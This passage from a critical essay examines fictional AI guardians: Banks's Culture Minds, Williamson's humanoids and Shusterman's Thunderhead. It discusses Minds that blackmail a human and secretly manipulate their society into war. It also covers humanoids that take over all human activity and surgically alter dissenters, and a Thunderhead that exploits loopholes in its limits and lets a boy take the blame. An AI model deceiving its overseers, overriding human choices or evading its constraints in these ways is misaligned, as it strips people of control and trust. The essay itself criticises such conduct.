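The comparison also has a statistical weakness. A single planet is useless as a control, so Earth would have to be one of many, and the Minds would have to choose more or less at random which societies to help and which to leave alone. If they help the societies that look most promising and use the rest as controls, intervention will look more effective than it is.

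Banks later compared intervention with non-intervention in *Inversions* (1998), where two outsiders, apparently both from the Culture, live in different countries on the same backward world. One is a doctor who influences her king for the better, following what Sci Phi Journal calls a "Theory of Beneficial Intervention". The other is a bodyguard who protects his country's ruler without trying to change anything. The king survives and his country improves, while the bodyguard's ruler is killed by a concubine whose family his soldiers had destroyed. With one case of each approach, the contrast is only an illustration.

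An Earth that Contact has set aside would look to its inhabitants just like the one in Ball's zoo hypothesis. Universe Today's *Beyond "Fermi's Paradox" VIII* quotes Ball's 1973 prediction that we shall never find the watchers, because they don't want us to and have the technology to make sure of it. Finding them would therefore refute the hypothesis, but no observation could confirm it. Contact's motive is different, though, because it leaves Earth alone for the sake of a study it is conducting mostly on other planets, not to preserve a wilderness. That is closer to Ball's laboratory variant, which he called "morbid" and "grotesque", except that Banks's Earth is the experiment's control, so secret meddling here would ruin Contact's science as well as ours.

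This leaves Earth less protected than a wilderness, since the reason for leaving it alone lasts only as long as the study is useful. Banks had already implied that the isolation would end. An appendix to *Consider Phlebas* (1987) is presented as part of an information pack that Contact approved for Earth, with a text dated 2110.

The study could still be long by human standards. Nielsen (2015), in *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*, points out that the ten thousand years of human civilisation would be only 1 per cent of the history of a civilisation a million years old. The equivalent for us is a century, and humans already run research projects longer than that. He also imagines aliens arriving after a nuclear war in 1962 and working out from the craters and dead satellites how far we had advanced. Observers could still learn from a society that destroyed itself, and if they cared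 only about keeping their control group free of interference, they would have to let it happen.

The astrophysicist Duncan Forgan has objected that the speed of light would prevent any civilisation from imposing a no-contact policy on a whole galaxy, and that a single dissident group with a spacecraft could break such a policy. Banks gives Contact faster-than-light ships and has it track its own dissidents. Contact has much less control over other advanced civilisations, some of which are as strong as the Culture.

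### Five billion dead

The Chelgrians of *Look to Windward* (2000) live under a strict caste system. Contact's Minds concluded that the castes were holding them back, and its agents secretly fostered a movement for equality. The reformers gained power, the lower castes took revenge on their former masters, and civil war followed. The war ended after the Culture admitted its part in causing it. Publishers Weekly's *LOOK TO WINDWARD* and *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013) both put the death toll at five billion. Johnson, who presents a podcast on classic science fiction, gives four and a half billion in around 50 days.

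The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* asks why the Minds didn't foresee this, and finds no explanation in the novel. Its best guess is that their power is mostly the power of control, so they can predict people who speak their language and use their drugs but not strangers in a conflict. Banks gave a more embarrassing reason in *LOOK TO WINDWARD was published in 2000*, a page on his website, where he says that the agents were "trying to finesse it too much". Once they could almost guarantee success, the art lay in achieving it with minimal resources, even though the Culture's means were nearly unlimited and other people bore the risk. On Chel they carried this too far. Banks speaks there of "millions" of deaths, which understates the toll in his own book.

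The agents' excuse is that Chelgrians are unusual, being both predators and a caste society. Banks says this isn't good enough, and he is right, because the excuse is only that their statistics didn't cover such a species. The Minds could learn little about Chelgrians from a good record with other kinds of species. Averages also hide the size of the failures. If ninety-nine interventions each saved forty million lives and the hundredth went as badly as Chel, Contact could report a success rate of 99 per cent. Yet the hundred interventions together would have killed about a billion more people than they saved. Strange Horizons concludes more generally that good intentions cannot guarantee good results, even with the Minds' intelligence behind them. A policy of case-by-case judgment could allow for this by requiring much stronger evidence for intervening whenever the worst outcome is a war.

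The Culture faces the consequences years later. Quilan, a Chelgrian soldier whose wife died in the war, travels to Masaq', an artificial ring-shaped world with billions of inhabitants, supposedly to persuade the exiled composer Ziller to come home. His real mission is to destroy the Mind that runs Masaq' and kill as many people as the war did. His masters have hidden this even from his own memory until he arrives. The Mind already knows and prevents the attack. It fought in an earlier war and has never got over the killing it did. After arranging for a successor, it dies at the end of Ziller's concert, and Quilan chooses to die with it.

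The Culture then sends an artificial assassin after the Chelgrian plotters. As The New Atlantis notes, it kills one of them with extraordinary cruelty and stays to watch the body, although nobody else is there to be frightened. The Culture regrets what it did to Chel but does not give up Special Circumstances.

### A world with several guardians

*Matter* (2008) is about the Sarl, a people who already have several guardian species. The Sarl are human in Banks's broad sense of the word, and they fight with early industrial weapons on one level of Sursamen, an ancient artificial planet made of nested shells. The Oct, a species that controls travel between the levels, answer to the Nariscene, who answer to the Morthanveld, a civilisation about as powerful as the Culture.

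Prince Ferbin sees the Sarl king's deputy murder the king after a battle and escapes with his servant, Holse. Ferbin goes up the hierarchy asking for justice, but the patrons decline to interfere in the affairs of a less developed people. Meanwhile, the Oct have been interfering by secretly helping the Sarl in their war, because they want something in a buried city that a giant waterfall is uncovering on the next level. Strange Horizons notes that none of the galaxy's major powers has been paying attention.

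Ferbin's sister, Djan Seriy, left home years earlier and became a Special Circumstances agent. She can't freely use the Culture's power there, because Sursamen lies in another civilization's sphere of influence and the Culture doesn't want to offend the Morthanveld. The Oct dig up an old machine that tries to destroy the whole planet. Ferbin and Djan Seriy die stopping it, and Holse goes home with the Culture's backing to enter politics.

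Each layer of patrons treats the one below as responsible for the Sarl, so the least advanced patron, the Oct, can do as it likes while its superiors cite non-interference. The Sarl have no regular way to complain to anyone above the Oct. Ferbin gets as far as he does because he is a prince and his sister works for the Culture. The New Atlantis reads the novel as a story of "mentoring" and assumes that the Sarl will end up with a Culture-dominated government. The last pages make that plausible, but for most of the book the Sarl suffer much more from the strongest powers' inattention than from their guidance.

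### Liberal intervention or empire

The international relations scholar Chris Brown examined Special Circumstances in a 2001 article in the journal *Millennium*. He found some resemblance to Western military interventions, but concluded that the Culture is a liberal utopia, the best that the West could become without scarcity, rather than the West itself. In *Chris Brown on The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), he compared the Culture's activities to the "Responsibility to Protect", the principle that outsiders should act when a state fails to protect its people from atrocities, and remarked that the Culture is "pretty sure it knows best".

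Other critics are harsher. *The New Atlantis* calls the Culture "neoconservatism on the greatest imaginable scale" and compares its foreign policy to that of George W. Bush, whom Banks despised. Sherryl Vint argues that the Culture defines good works as moving others towards its own standard. Patricia Kerslake argues in *Science Fiction and Empire* (2007) that the Culture hardly needs force, because its way of life is so attractive that competitors can only win by joining it.

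Banks rejected the word "empire" for the Culture. He said that empires take over other peoples to enslave and exploit them, and that one might as well call the Culture "an agrarian commune". The novels mostly support him. After the Culture defeats the Idirans, a warlike religious empire, only a few of the survivors join it, and others settle in independent habitats. The Culture wants no land, labour or tribute, so it lacks the usual motive for disguising conquest as help. Kerslake's objection is also too broad, since it would make any society that people would like to live in count as imperial. The novels may even make Contact look worse than it is, since, as Binder (2020) notes in *A Liberal Order Beyond Earth*, Banks sets them in the Culture's borderlands, where things are most likely to go wrong.

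The Culture does benefit from intervening, however. Banks writes that its humans would find a life of mere enjoyment slightly empty, and need Contact's good works "to let them feel vicariously useful". Serving that need will make it hard for Contact to conclude that it should leave a society alone.

The more serious charge is that Contact doesn't answer to the people it acts upon. Banks describes the Culture as settling its own disputes by ballot, and in local matters everyone who can reasonably claim to be affected may vote. Special Circumstances could object that a fair ballot is impossible under a caste system, and that the upper castes would have used any warning to crush the reformers. Both points may be true, but the Chelgrians had no chance to argue otherwise, because they didn't learn who had been steering their politics until the war had started.

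## Living under the Culture's Minds: free citizens or pets

The Culture's citizens may vote on almost anything, unlike the Chelgrians, who had no vote on what Contact did to them. But the citizens live among machines so much more capable than they are that their votes may have little effect. A Mind runs the transport, factories and communications of a typical Orbital, the ring-shaped habitat where most people live, and every starship has a Mind that controls it as a brain controls a body. Banks's characters and critics repeatedly ask whether anyone can be free in such a society, and Banks gave more than one answer.

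### Order without laws

Nobody in the Culture has to work. In "A Few Notes on the Culture", Banks explains that machines that aren't conscious do the necessary jobs, and that human labour has become "something indistinguishable from play, or a hobby". Conscious machines aren't exploited either. A computer that could run a whole factory would astonish us, but the Culture's AIs see it as a glorified calculator, no more exploited than an insect that pollinates a tree whose fruit someone later eats.

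The Culture has no written laws and relies mostly on manners to govern behavior. When people behave badly, others refuse to speak to them, stop inviting them to parties, or publish sarcastic anonymous articles about them on the information network. A murderer gets an offer of treatment and a slap-drone, a machine that follows the killer for life to prevent another murder. People who are violent but haven't killed anyone get milder versions of this. Would-be tyrants usually end up playing elaborate games of conquest, many of them in virtual reality.

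In the novels, the Minds' strongest taboo is against reading human brains, which they could easily do but regard as disgusting. Fetlińska (2018), in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, quotes *Excession*, which calls thought and memory "practically the only form of private property the Culture recognized".

Any citizen, human or machine, may propose a ballot on any issue at any time. A supervising machine, such as the Hub at the centre of an Orbital, then usually carries out the result and monitors it. The humans involved mostly serve by rota as go-betweens. One of the few rules the Culture applies strictly is that the more people want power, the less access to it they should have.

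Citizens' choices can also reveal social problems without a vote. Citizens can change sex over about a year, so if society treated one sex better, people would drift towards it until the imbalance became obvious. Most can also release drugs into their own blood at will, and if everyone chose to stay drugged, that would show something was badly wrong with ordinary life. These signals would be hard to fake because they come from what people do. But someone still has to respond to them, and in practice that would mostly be the Minds.

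### The pet argument

Banks gave his critics a useful phrase when he wrote that humans have "a status somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". In the essay, he was only explaining that starships don't need crews, and he applied the phrase equally to drones, which are machines of roughly human intelligence. The Culture treats both humans and drones as full citizens. But he later used the phrase more loosely. In an interview with Conyers (2011), *In conversation with David Conyers*, he said that humans have this status "to the Minds", without mentioning the running of ships, and added that in a way they give the Minds a reason to live.

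A reader in the MetaFilter discussion *The Culture represents the place we might hope to get to* makes the point without the phrase. The Culture is egalitarian because the Minds want it to be, and it is hard to see why they should want that. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. The Minds could override any vote, since machines carry out the results.
2. Humans contribute nothing that the Minds need.
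3. Humans depend on the Minds' goodwill for their food, their safety and the air they breathe.
4. Human freedom is therefore a gift, and the Minds could take it back.

Banks doesn't deny that the Minds could override a vote, but he replies that they wouldn't want to. Other AIs design them to want to live, to seek experience and understanding, and to enjoy their own thoughts. That list doesn't include fondness for humans, but in a passage of *Look to Windward* that Fetlińska discusses, Banks says that a civilisation's AIs keep something of their makers' character, and that it would be foolish to build a superior mind that loathed you. Some civilisations tried to make "perfect" AIs with no trace of their own values, and these AIs almost immediately Sublimed, or left the material universe. So an AI that stays to run a habitat has probably inherited some attachment to the sort of people who live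 there.

The weak point is that AIs have built other AIs for nearly all of the Culture's history, so humans have to trust each generation of Minds to pass on the attachment. The Culture also deliberately avoids controlling the process tightly. Leach (2018), in *Iain M. Banks*, quotes *The Player of Games* on how a drone's character develops unplanned while its mind takes shape, a risk the Culture accepts for the sake of individuality. A few AIs turn out badly and must choose between redesign, a limited role and a supervised exile.

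Banks also argued that nobody can hold much power in space. A state can besiege rebels on a planet, but a self-sufficient habitat can go its own way, and a ruler who destroys it loses whatever made it worth ruling. The result is "socialism within, anarchy without". This explains well why no Mind rules the other Minds. It gives much less reason to think the passengers are free, because it is the ship that becomes independent, and the ship is a Mind. Banks more or less concedes this when he says that a starship limits which votes are workable, and that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when people suggest a detour to watch a supernova.

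Banks nearly agrees with the claim that humans contribute nothing. He told Conyers that machines can do everything better than humans except be human and, arguably, have fun. He answers that the Minds keep people for enjoyment rather than usefulness. A machine could fill the universe with copies of itself, he says in the essay, but "where is the fun in that?" Minds delight in what they don't yet know, and people are a good source of it. In *Excession*, a large ship describes how it became fascinated with its inhabitants by caring for them. It trades gossip with other ships about whose relationships lasted and whose careers flourished.

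That makes the Minds sound like spectators who want people to go on living and surprising them, but don't necessarily want people to run the Culture. People also compete for the Minds' attention with a pastime the Minds call Infinite Fun, in which they invent universes with different physical laws and play in them.

A mild interest may be enough, however, because supporting people takes so little of the Minds' resources. By Banks's figures, the matter in one Earth-sized planet would make 1,500 Orbitals, each with room for perhaps 50 billion people. That would house the entire Culture more than twice over, and the Culture doesn't need to use planets, because a typical solar system's loose debris is enough for at least one Orbital. As with Stapledon's Symbiotics, though, the Minds' restraint proves little, because they give up so little by it.

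Humans in the Culture depend on the Minds, so it matters a great deal whether they can leave. Banks says they can. A citizen who renounces the Culture for another civilisation loses access to the Culture's technology, and Contact supervises the arrival so that the newcomer doesn't start with too great an advantage over the locals. Contact may also interfere later if it sees fit. These terms are strict, but they are meant to protect the civilisation the citizen joins.

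Groups have left the Culture on much better terms. Just before the Idiran War, ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight, and the minority that opposed fighting declared itself neutral. Many members of this Peace faction never came back, and after the war it still had millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals. Few dissenters in fiction get to secede with their homes and wealth intact. But the faction also kept its Minds, and nobody in the Culture can live without Minds and keep anything like the same standard of living.

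The premises therefore survive in a softened form, but "pet" implies more than dependence. Owners decide what a pet eats, whether it breeds and often when it dies, while Culture humans decide these things for themselves. They usually live for 350 to 400 years, and they can choose immortality or sleep through an age they find dull. The counterargument is that a slave whose master never gives an order is still a slave. If human freedom depends on the Minds' good character, it matters how the Minds behave when they badly want something, which is the subject of two of the novels.

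### A games player and his blackmailer

Gurgeh, the hero of *The Player of Games*, is a famous board game player who has grown bored with success. Special Circumstances asks him to make a long journey but won't explain it until he agrees. While he hesitates, Mawhrin-Skel, a drone apparently expelled from Special Circumstances for its unstable personality, persuades him to cheat in a match to win it more perfectly than anyone ever has. He cheats but still misses the perfect win. The drone has recorded everything and threatens to expose him unless he accepts the mission and gets the drone reinstated.

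Gurgeh travels for two years to Azad and beats the emperor at the game on which the empire rests. As a great fire closes in on the castle, the emperor tries to kill him. Gurgeh's companion, a drone called Flere-Imsaho, deflects the shot, which kills the emperor instead. The drone won't say whether it meant to, but it admits that the Culture used Gurgeh to bring down the empire. It never tells him that it was also Mawhrin-Skel, the machine that blackmailed him, and it tells the reader only in the last sentences of the book.

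The blackmail works because the Culture relies on reputation to keep order. Reputation is almost the only thing a person there can lose, so anyone with a damaging recording has real power over its subject. There is also no court to complain to, and Gurgeh could ask his friends or the Hub for help only by revealing the secret himself.

Special Circumstances could say in its defence that it needed Gurgeh. A Mind would presumably have played the game better, but Azad's rulers believed that the game revealed who deserved to rule, and a human novice could discredit that belief in a way that an all-powerful machine could not. If so, this is a rare case in which the Minds need something from a human, and they coerce him to get it. Gurgeh was safer when they had no use for him, which counts against the pet argument's assumption that people would be more secure if they were useful.

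Banks compares Contact to an army, which isn't typical of the peaceful country it serves. The comparison is partly fair, but Gurgeh was a civilian at home when the drone entrapped him. Banks also told Conyers that people should be as free as possible, but not free to "consistently and wilfully deceive others". By that standard Special Circumstances wronged Gurgeh, even though the mission ended a vicious regime.

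### The war plot and the mind-reading ship

In *Excession* the Minds deceive nearly everyone. The Affront are a spacefaring species who torment their subject peoples and their own females for pleasure. A few Minds decide it would be wrong to let this go on, so they manipulate the Affront into seizing a store of mothballed Culture warships. The theft is meant to justify a war that, Kirkus Reviews notes, the Affront "can't possibly win". Other Minds begin to suspect a conspiracy. The war ends almost as soon as it begins, when the mysterious alien object at the centre of the crisis vanishes.

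The whole Culture had voted on whether to fight the Idirans. The conspirators try to arrange the facts so that war will look like the only reasonable choice, without falsifying or overruling a vote. This seems a more likely way for a Mind to get round a democracy than open disobedience, and harder to detect. An Orbital's Hub is its library, its switchboard and its main link with the rest of the Culture, so voters learn most of what they know about distant events through machines.

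Humans can do little about the conspiracy because they hardly know of it. Fetlińska quotes the critic David Pattie's remark that the main story "is played out over their heads by the Minds". She takes a kinder view herself, arguing that the Minds share emotions, bodies and a love of stories with humans, and that this likeness leads them to look after people instead of disposing of them. She may well be right about the cause, but the conspirators deceive their own society because they feel so much sympathy for the Affront's victims.

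The same novel has a ship called the *Grey Area*, which reads minds without permission. It does so largely to find people guilty of genocide, but the other Minds still shun it and call it *Meatfucker*. Their reaction suggests that the taboo is strong, as does the remark in *Look to Windward* that if the Culture ever wrote down its laws, the privacy of thought would come first. In that book, the Mind of Masaq' discovers the weapon in Quilan's head without reading his thoughts, although billions of lives are at stake.

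The only penalty for the *Grey Area*, a ship that can enter anyone's head, is that other Minds shun it, much as people in the Culture shun a boor at a party. The Culture assigns slap-drones to follow human killers, but it assigns nothing to follow the ship. Shunning works well on a Mind that cares what its peers think, but the Minds that most need stopping are those that no longer care.

### Being needed

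Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, would object to the Minds even if they behaved perfectly. His essay *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) compares them with Aslan, the divine lion of C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, who defeats the White Witch while the four children who are supposed to be the heroes do little. In the Culture, he says, the Minds have taken over the role of main character, and they "don't need the humans, and yet the humans need to be needed".

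Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine the same health, wealth, freedom and length of life without any Minds nearby. Anyone who would prefer that life, he argues, has admitted that the Minds are a drawback. Replying that the wealth would be impossible without them only explains why people have to accept the drawback. Good works abroad don't solve the problem either, since a Mind could do them better and faster. He also dislikes how little people grow. They ask a Mind for what they want instead of working it out themselves, and after four hundred years they die no cleverer than before. He would let people grow slowly into Minds themselves. Failing that, he would keep superintelligences off the humans' "playing field" or give humans different emotional needs.

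His readers raised several objections. One reader asked what happens when people grow at different speeds. Among six billion people, somebody will want to become a Mind at once and will then overshadow everyone else, as Banks's machines do. To prevent this, something would have to hold the fastest back, which sounds like a guardian enforcing a ceiling on intelligence.

Another reader argued that the Minds would need humans, since economists teach that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. A third reader answered with a calculation. Suppose a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets with the resources that a human would use to make one of either. Two Minds can then make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets between them, while a Mind and a human can make only 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. Anyone who cared about output would replace the human with a second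 Mind. The calculation is correct, so trade can't be what protects people in the Culture, who are safe because nobody there is trying to maximise output.

Banks told Strange Horizons that people in the Culture make art because they enjoy it, knowing at the back of their minds that "almost any Mind could do it better". That knowledge need not spoil their enjoyment, since nearly everyone who plays chess or the piano today could name someone better and plays anyway. Very few people have ever had a major role in history, so most would lose little if the Minds took over that role.

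But Yudkowsky's complaint is mainly about decisions with lasting consequences, and games don't provide those. It also applies fully to ambitious people. Gurgeh has everything the Culture can offer an amateur, and he cheats because he wants to be the best. People like him could in principle become Minds, and a few eccentrics in the novels do. No Mind forbids it, but others consider it rude, which discourages the kind of growth Yudkowsky wants.

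### Whose wishes?

In a 2009 essay for The New Atlantis, Alan Jacobs says that all power in the Culture remains with the Minds, and he questions whether the citizens' contentment is their own doing. The Minds invented the citizens' language, Marain, to shape how its speakers think. This seems to work, since a drone notices Gurgeh's personality changing when he spends a long time speaking the language of Azad. Jacobs says the Minds also oversee entertainment and hormones, so resentment has little chance to become a habit.

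Jacobs's point about language is a good one, and Banks didn't dispute it. He told Strange Horizons that Marain encourages people to think clearly and even humanely, and so is "not really culturally neutral at all". People have trouble noticing a bias in the language they think in. But every language has some bias, and Banks says that not everyone in the Culture speaks Marain. Jacobs's point about hormones is weaker, because each person, not a Mind, controls their own drug glands.

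Jacobs also describes an episode in *Look to Windward*. Everyone on Masaq' can experience Ziller's concert in a perfect simulation, but people want to be there in person and the stadium has limited seats. To get tickets, they invite people they can't stand to dinner, book cruises with them and even agree to go camping. They have effectively reinvented money. Jacobs takes this as proof that no society can abolish scarcity or longing, and he concludes that utopia needs struggle and even enemies. The ticket trade is weak support for the claim about enemies. It is better evidence against his picture of the Minds as managers of desire, because the Hub is delighted by the trade and lets it continue.

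### Where the Minds hold back

Leach compares the relationship between Minds and citizens to that of parent and child. Everyone carries a terminal, a small device that connects them to the Hub. If someone falls off a cliff, the terminal relays the scream and a drone may catch them. The Culture's frightening stories begin with someone leaving their terminal behind, much as fairy tales begin with a child straying from the path. Terminals also make it hard to get away with a crime. People can ask the Minds to stop listening, and as far as Jacobs can tell, the Minds do.

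Yet the same machines will let people make terrible choices. When Linter wanted to stay on Earth without his Culture body, the *Arbitrary* disagreed and considered whether he was mad. It couldn't reasonably decide that he was, so it did what he asked. A doctor would likewise respect a competent adult's refusal of treatment, though a parent wouldn't defer to a child in this way. But a patient can ask a court to overrule the doctor, whereas the ship alone judged whether Linter was sane.

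The *Sleeper Service*, the ship that races to the crisis in *Excession*, is much less restrained about meddling in human lives. Decades earlier it let a love affair develop between two humans, Dajeil and Genar-Hofoen. They changed sex in turn until each was pregnant by the other. He was unfaithful, she attacked him and killed the child he was carrying, and she has since spent forty years in seclusion on the ship with her own pregnancy suspended. The ship blames itself, and it will help with the crisis only if the other Minds send Genar-Hofoen to see her. When Dajeil says she doesn't want to see him, the ship's human-shaped avatar cries, "But I brought him all this way!" They do eventually talk, and the ship lets them decide what to do next. She decides to have the baby and stays on the ship, while he returns to the Affront in an Affront body, his reward for coming.

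The Minds mostly don't interfere in people's private lives. People choose what to think, whom to love, what to do with their bodies and whether to stay in the Culture. Giving them free food and housing doesn't steer them, because they ask for these things and may refuse them. The Minds manage almost everything else, including public safety, the implementation of votes, the design of new Minds and relations with other civilisations. Much of this is harmless, because few people want to run a life-support system. Problems arise when the Minds want something from people's private lives for the sake of what they manage.

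When Banks writes about votes on starships, he calls the humans "guests", a closer description than "pets", which is too harsh. Guests can do as they like in their rooms and leave when they choose, and a decent host doesn't read their letters. But they have no say in the host's business and no remedy if it comes to involve them. Gurgeh, for example, goes home after Azad without ever learning who blackmailed him.

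## When a machine must prevent all harm: Williamson's humanoids and Shusterman's Thunderhead

A Culture ship granted Linter's request to give up the body that would have kept him alive for centuries, although it thought he was making a mistake. The robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, July 1947) could not have granted it, because they may not let anyone come to harm. The story shows the consequences of that rule step by step.

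### From the driving ban to the operating table

Underhill sells clumsy household androids in the small town of Two Rivers. He finds a new showroom run by small black machines called humanoids, all controlled by a single brain on a distant planet, Wing IV. Their Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm".

The humanoids begin with people's livelihoods. One of them asks Underhill to sign over his property in exchange for its services, and tells him that he has no real choice, because men no longer need to look after themselves. Every home gets a free trial. One of Underhill's salesmen resigns because his own humanoid has told him he needn't work, and the bank stops lending to Underhill. When Underhill, distressed, drives through a red light, a humanoid helping the police tells him that driving is much too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid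 driver. It adds that once everyone is "completely supervised" there will be no need for police. So far the humanoids have hurt nobody, and most of the town is delighted with them.

Then the humanoids rebuild Underhill's house, with doors that only they can open. They take away the tools in his workshop. His wife, Aurora, may not cook, because kitchens contain knives, and they take her novels because the characters are unhappy and in danger. Their daughter was going to be a great musician, but she sees little point in practising when the machines play so much better. All this makes people miserable, and the humanoids treat misery as another harm, which they cure with brain surgery.

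Aurora's lodger, an old man called Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. An earlier discovery of his had led to a war that devastated Wing IV, and he wanted machines that would protect people from one another and that nobody could misuse. He therefore designed the central brain so that no human, including him, could tamper with it. He has been running from it for nearly fifty years. With Underhill's help he aims a beam at Wing IV, 109 light-years away, but it fails, and the humanoids operate on him. He wakes up cheerful, with no memory of having built them. In a passage that Galaxy Press reprints, Underhill hastily tells his humanoid driver that he has just found out he is "perfectly happy" and that it won't have to operate on him. He rides home with folded hands, because there is nothing left for him to do.

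### Why nothing is left over

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction observes that the humanoids give priority to the last clause of their directive. This empties the other two. Almost any order carries some risk to somebody, so a machine that puts safety first will obey only the orders it would have chosen to carry out anyway. The reasoning applies to any guardian with the same duty:

1. Everything a person does freely carries some risk of harm.
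2. The guardian may not allow any risk that it could remove.
3. The guardian is able to remove the risk, by forbidding the act or doing it itself.
4. The guardian must therefore take over everything people do.

A machine that must prevent all harm can't leave humans any preserve. People can't escape Williamson's humanoids by moving, because the humanoids must protect all of mankind and follow it from planet to planet.

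People choke on their dinners and fall down their own stairs, so it is hard to deny that everything carries some risk. A guardian may lack the power to remove that risk. Underhill's androids, which splash the soup, leave their owners plenty to do. But owners keep that freedom only until somebody builds a better machine, and Sledge has already built one. A preserve therefore requires dropping the ban on allowing risk, so that the guardian is permitted to let some harm happen that it could have prevented.

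Letting the guardian ignore small risks doesn't work very well, because they add up over a lifetime. Suppose the humanoids allowed any act with at most a one-in-a-million chance of killing the person doing it. Someone who did thirty such things a day for eighty years would do about 876,000 of them. If each carried the maximum risk, the chance that one would be fatal is about 58 per cent. A guardian responsible for whole lives would find this intolerable and would keep lowering the limit.

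Counting the loss of freedom as a harm is more promising, and might have saved Aurora's novels. But it fails if the harm lies only in how people feel about losing their freedom, because the humanoids can surgically remove those feelings. Freedom would have to count even for people who no longer miss it. And the guardian would still weigh freedom against other harms, so people would have only as much freedom as it thought good for them.

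The most helpful limit would restrict which decisions a guardian may make, however large the risk. The guardian might have to let adults risk their own lives, or it might have no authority over some part of human affairs. Underhill could then use his lathe even if he was quite likely to lose a finger.

In *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, Stoddard reads the story as a reply to Isaac Asimov, whose robots may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Williamson reconsidered the benevolent robot that the magazine's readers already knew, rather than returning to the old plot of the monster that turns on its maker. The humanoids never malfunction or rebel, so making them more reliable would not have saved Two Rivers.

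### What Williamson had in mind

Williamson wrote in his notes for the story that its theme was that "the perfect machine would prove to be perfectly destructive". In *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), he said he wrote it just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had made people wonder what else they had built with good intentions. It grew out of an abandoned fragment about an astronaut whose robot companion could withstand heat, radiation and high gravity much better than he could.

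Much later, Williamson saw another source for the humanoids in his own childhood. He spent his first three years on a remote ranch in Mexico, where his mother feared scorpions, mountain lions and kidnappers. His father built a crib, and she kept him in it long after he needed to be crawling. He felt overprotected by people he "couldn't hate because I loved them". The floor was mud and did have scorpions on it, so his mother was probably right about the danger on any given day, but he still believed that the crib had done him lasting harm. The humanoids' directive has the same fault, because it makes them judge each hazard separately without considering what kind of life remains once all the hazards are gone.

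Williamson didn't always describe the story's target the same way. In 1983 he told Tibbetts, in *Wonder's Child*, that the humanoids were a sort of metaphor for a technology-driven society that limits the individual more and more. A reader who knew him in New Mexico recalls, in a comment on the Galaxy Press site, that when he suggested the story was about well-meaning tyranny, Williamson answered that it was about misused technology. This is one man's memory of a conversation, and the two readings are compatible. Williamson also told McCaffery that total freedom could be as destructive as total control.

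### The sequel's happy ending

John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*, wanted a sequel. He was interested in psychic powers and suggested that humans might resist by developing them. Williamson then wrote *The Humanoids* (1949), set about ninety years later. Its hero, the physicist Forester, is working on a secret weapon when the humanoids reach his planet. They end his research, and when his wife complains of boredom, they give her a drug that leaves her placid and childlike. He joins a band of rebels who can read minds or move objects by thought. One of them, a girl called Jane Carter, can travel between stars instantly, and together they set out to change the directive at its source.

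They fail. Forester's former clerk, Ironsmith, has been helping the humanoids build a second brain that can itself use psychic forces. The inventor, now called Mansfield, accepts the humanoids and patiently explains their benefits. Forester isn't persuaded, so the machines alter his mind. He wakes thirty years later, content and unable to see why he ever resisted. Jane is leaving for the Andromeda galaxy to choose planets for people and humanoids to settle.

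Kirkus Reviews finds *The Humanoids* more hopeful than the story, but Williamson meant the novel's ending as a tragedy, told from the viewpoint of people whom the machines had brainwashed into thinking they were happy. He admitted that it came out ambiguous. He saw reviews in some fifty newspapers, and no two agreed on what it meant.

The reviewers could not tell from Forester's praise whether the humanoids had cured him or destroyed him, because it would sound the same either way. The story raises the same problem on a smaller scale when Underhill claims to be happy out of fear. A guardian that alters the people it protects whenever they complain will eventually hear nothing but approval, which is then worthless as evidence, even to the guardian.

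### A domain the Thunderhead may not enter

Neal Shusterman's young adult trilogy, *Scythe* (2016), *Thunderhead* (2018) and *The Toll* (2019), places a strict limit on a similar power. The Thunderhead is a benevolent AI that governs a united Earth. It has ended poverty and disease, and people can reset their age. When someone dies in an accident, a revival centre usually revives them within days. When nearly all harm is reversible, a guardian can give people a great deal of freedom without giving up much safety, so the Thunderhead is tolerant. It lets bored teenagers jump off tall buildings for fun, which they call splatting, whereas the humanoids would have stopped them.

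The scythes are the exception. Nobody dies naturally and the population keeps growing, so human society has decided that some people must die permanently and that humans should choose them according to conscience. Scythes "glean", or kill, a quota of people, whom the Thunderhead may not revive. Their tenth commandment frees them from all laws but their own. The Thunderhead may not direct them, stop them or even speak to them, and they can search its records but must do so without its help.

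The humanoids lacked this kind of limit, but Shusterman's founders chose a strange place to apply it. Underhill wanted the freedom to risk his own fingers, while the scythes are free to kill other people, who have no say in how they use that power. The founders relied on choosing scythes who disliked the work, such as Faraday, who trains the young heroes, Citra and Rowan. Faraday models his choice of victims on the statistics of death from the age when people still died naturally, but Scythe Goddard enjoys killing crowds and wants to abolish the quota. The commandments forbid killing with bias or malice, but only other scythes can enforce them, and many scythes like Goddard's way of life.

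Rowan appears to kill Goddard and becomes an outlaw who hunts corrupt scythes, burning their bodies so that nobody can revive them. Citra becomes Scythe Anastasia, who gives her victims time to settle their affairs and lets them choose how they die.

### Loopholes and silence

The Thunderhead can see nearly everything the scythes do, and it looks for ways to act without breaking the letter of the law. In the first book it speaks to Citra while she is temporarily dead, reasoning that she is not a scythe's apprentice while she is dead. It gives her a name that leads her to discover that Faraday, whom everyone believes dead, is alive.

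In the second book, the Thunderhead learns of a plot to kill Citra and her mentor, Scythe Curie. It isn't allowed to warn them, so it has a human official drop hints to Greyson Tolliver, a lonely student it has more or less brought up. Greyson works out the rest and stops their car before it reaches the explosives. To keep its own part deniable, the Thunderhead lets him take the blame. He is officially classed as an "unsavory", the status given to troublemakers. The Thunderhead doesn't speak to unsavories, so Greyson loses the nearest thing he had to a parent. He then uses his new status to get close to the plotters.

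Both tricks rely on the claim that the Thunderhead only supplied information and a human freely did the rest. This excuse is weak because the Thunderhead knew Greyson better than anyone alive did and could predict what he would do with a hint. It had secretly interfered in the scythes' affairs and made an uninformed boy bear the consequences.

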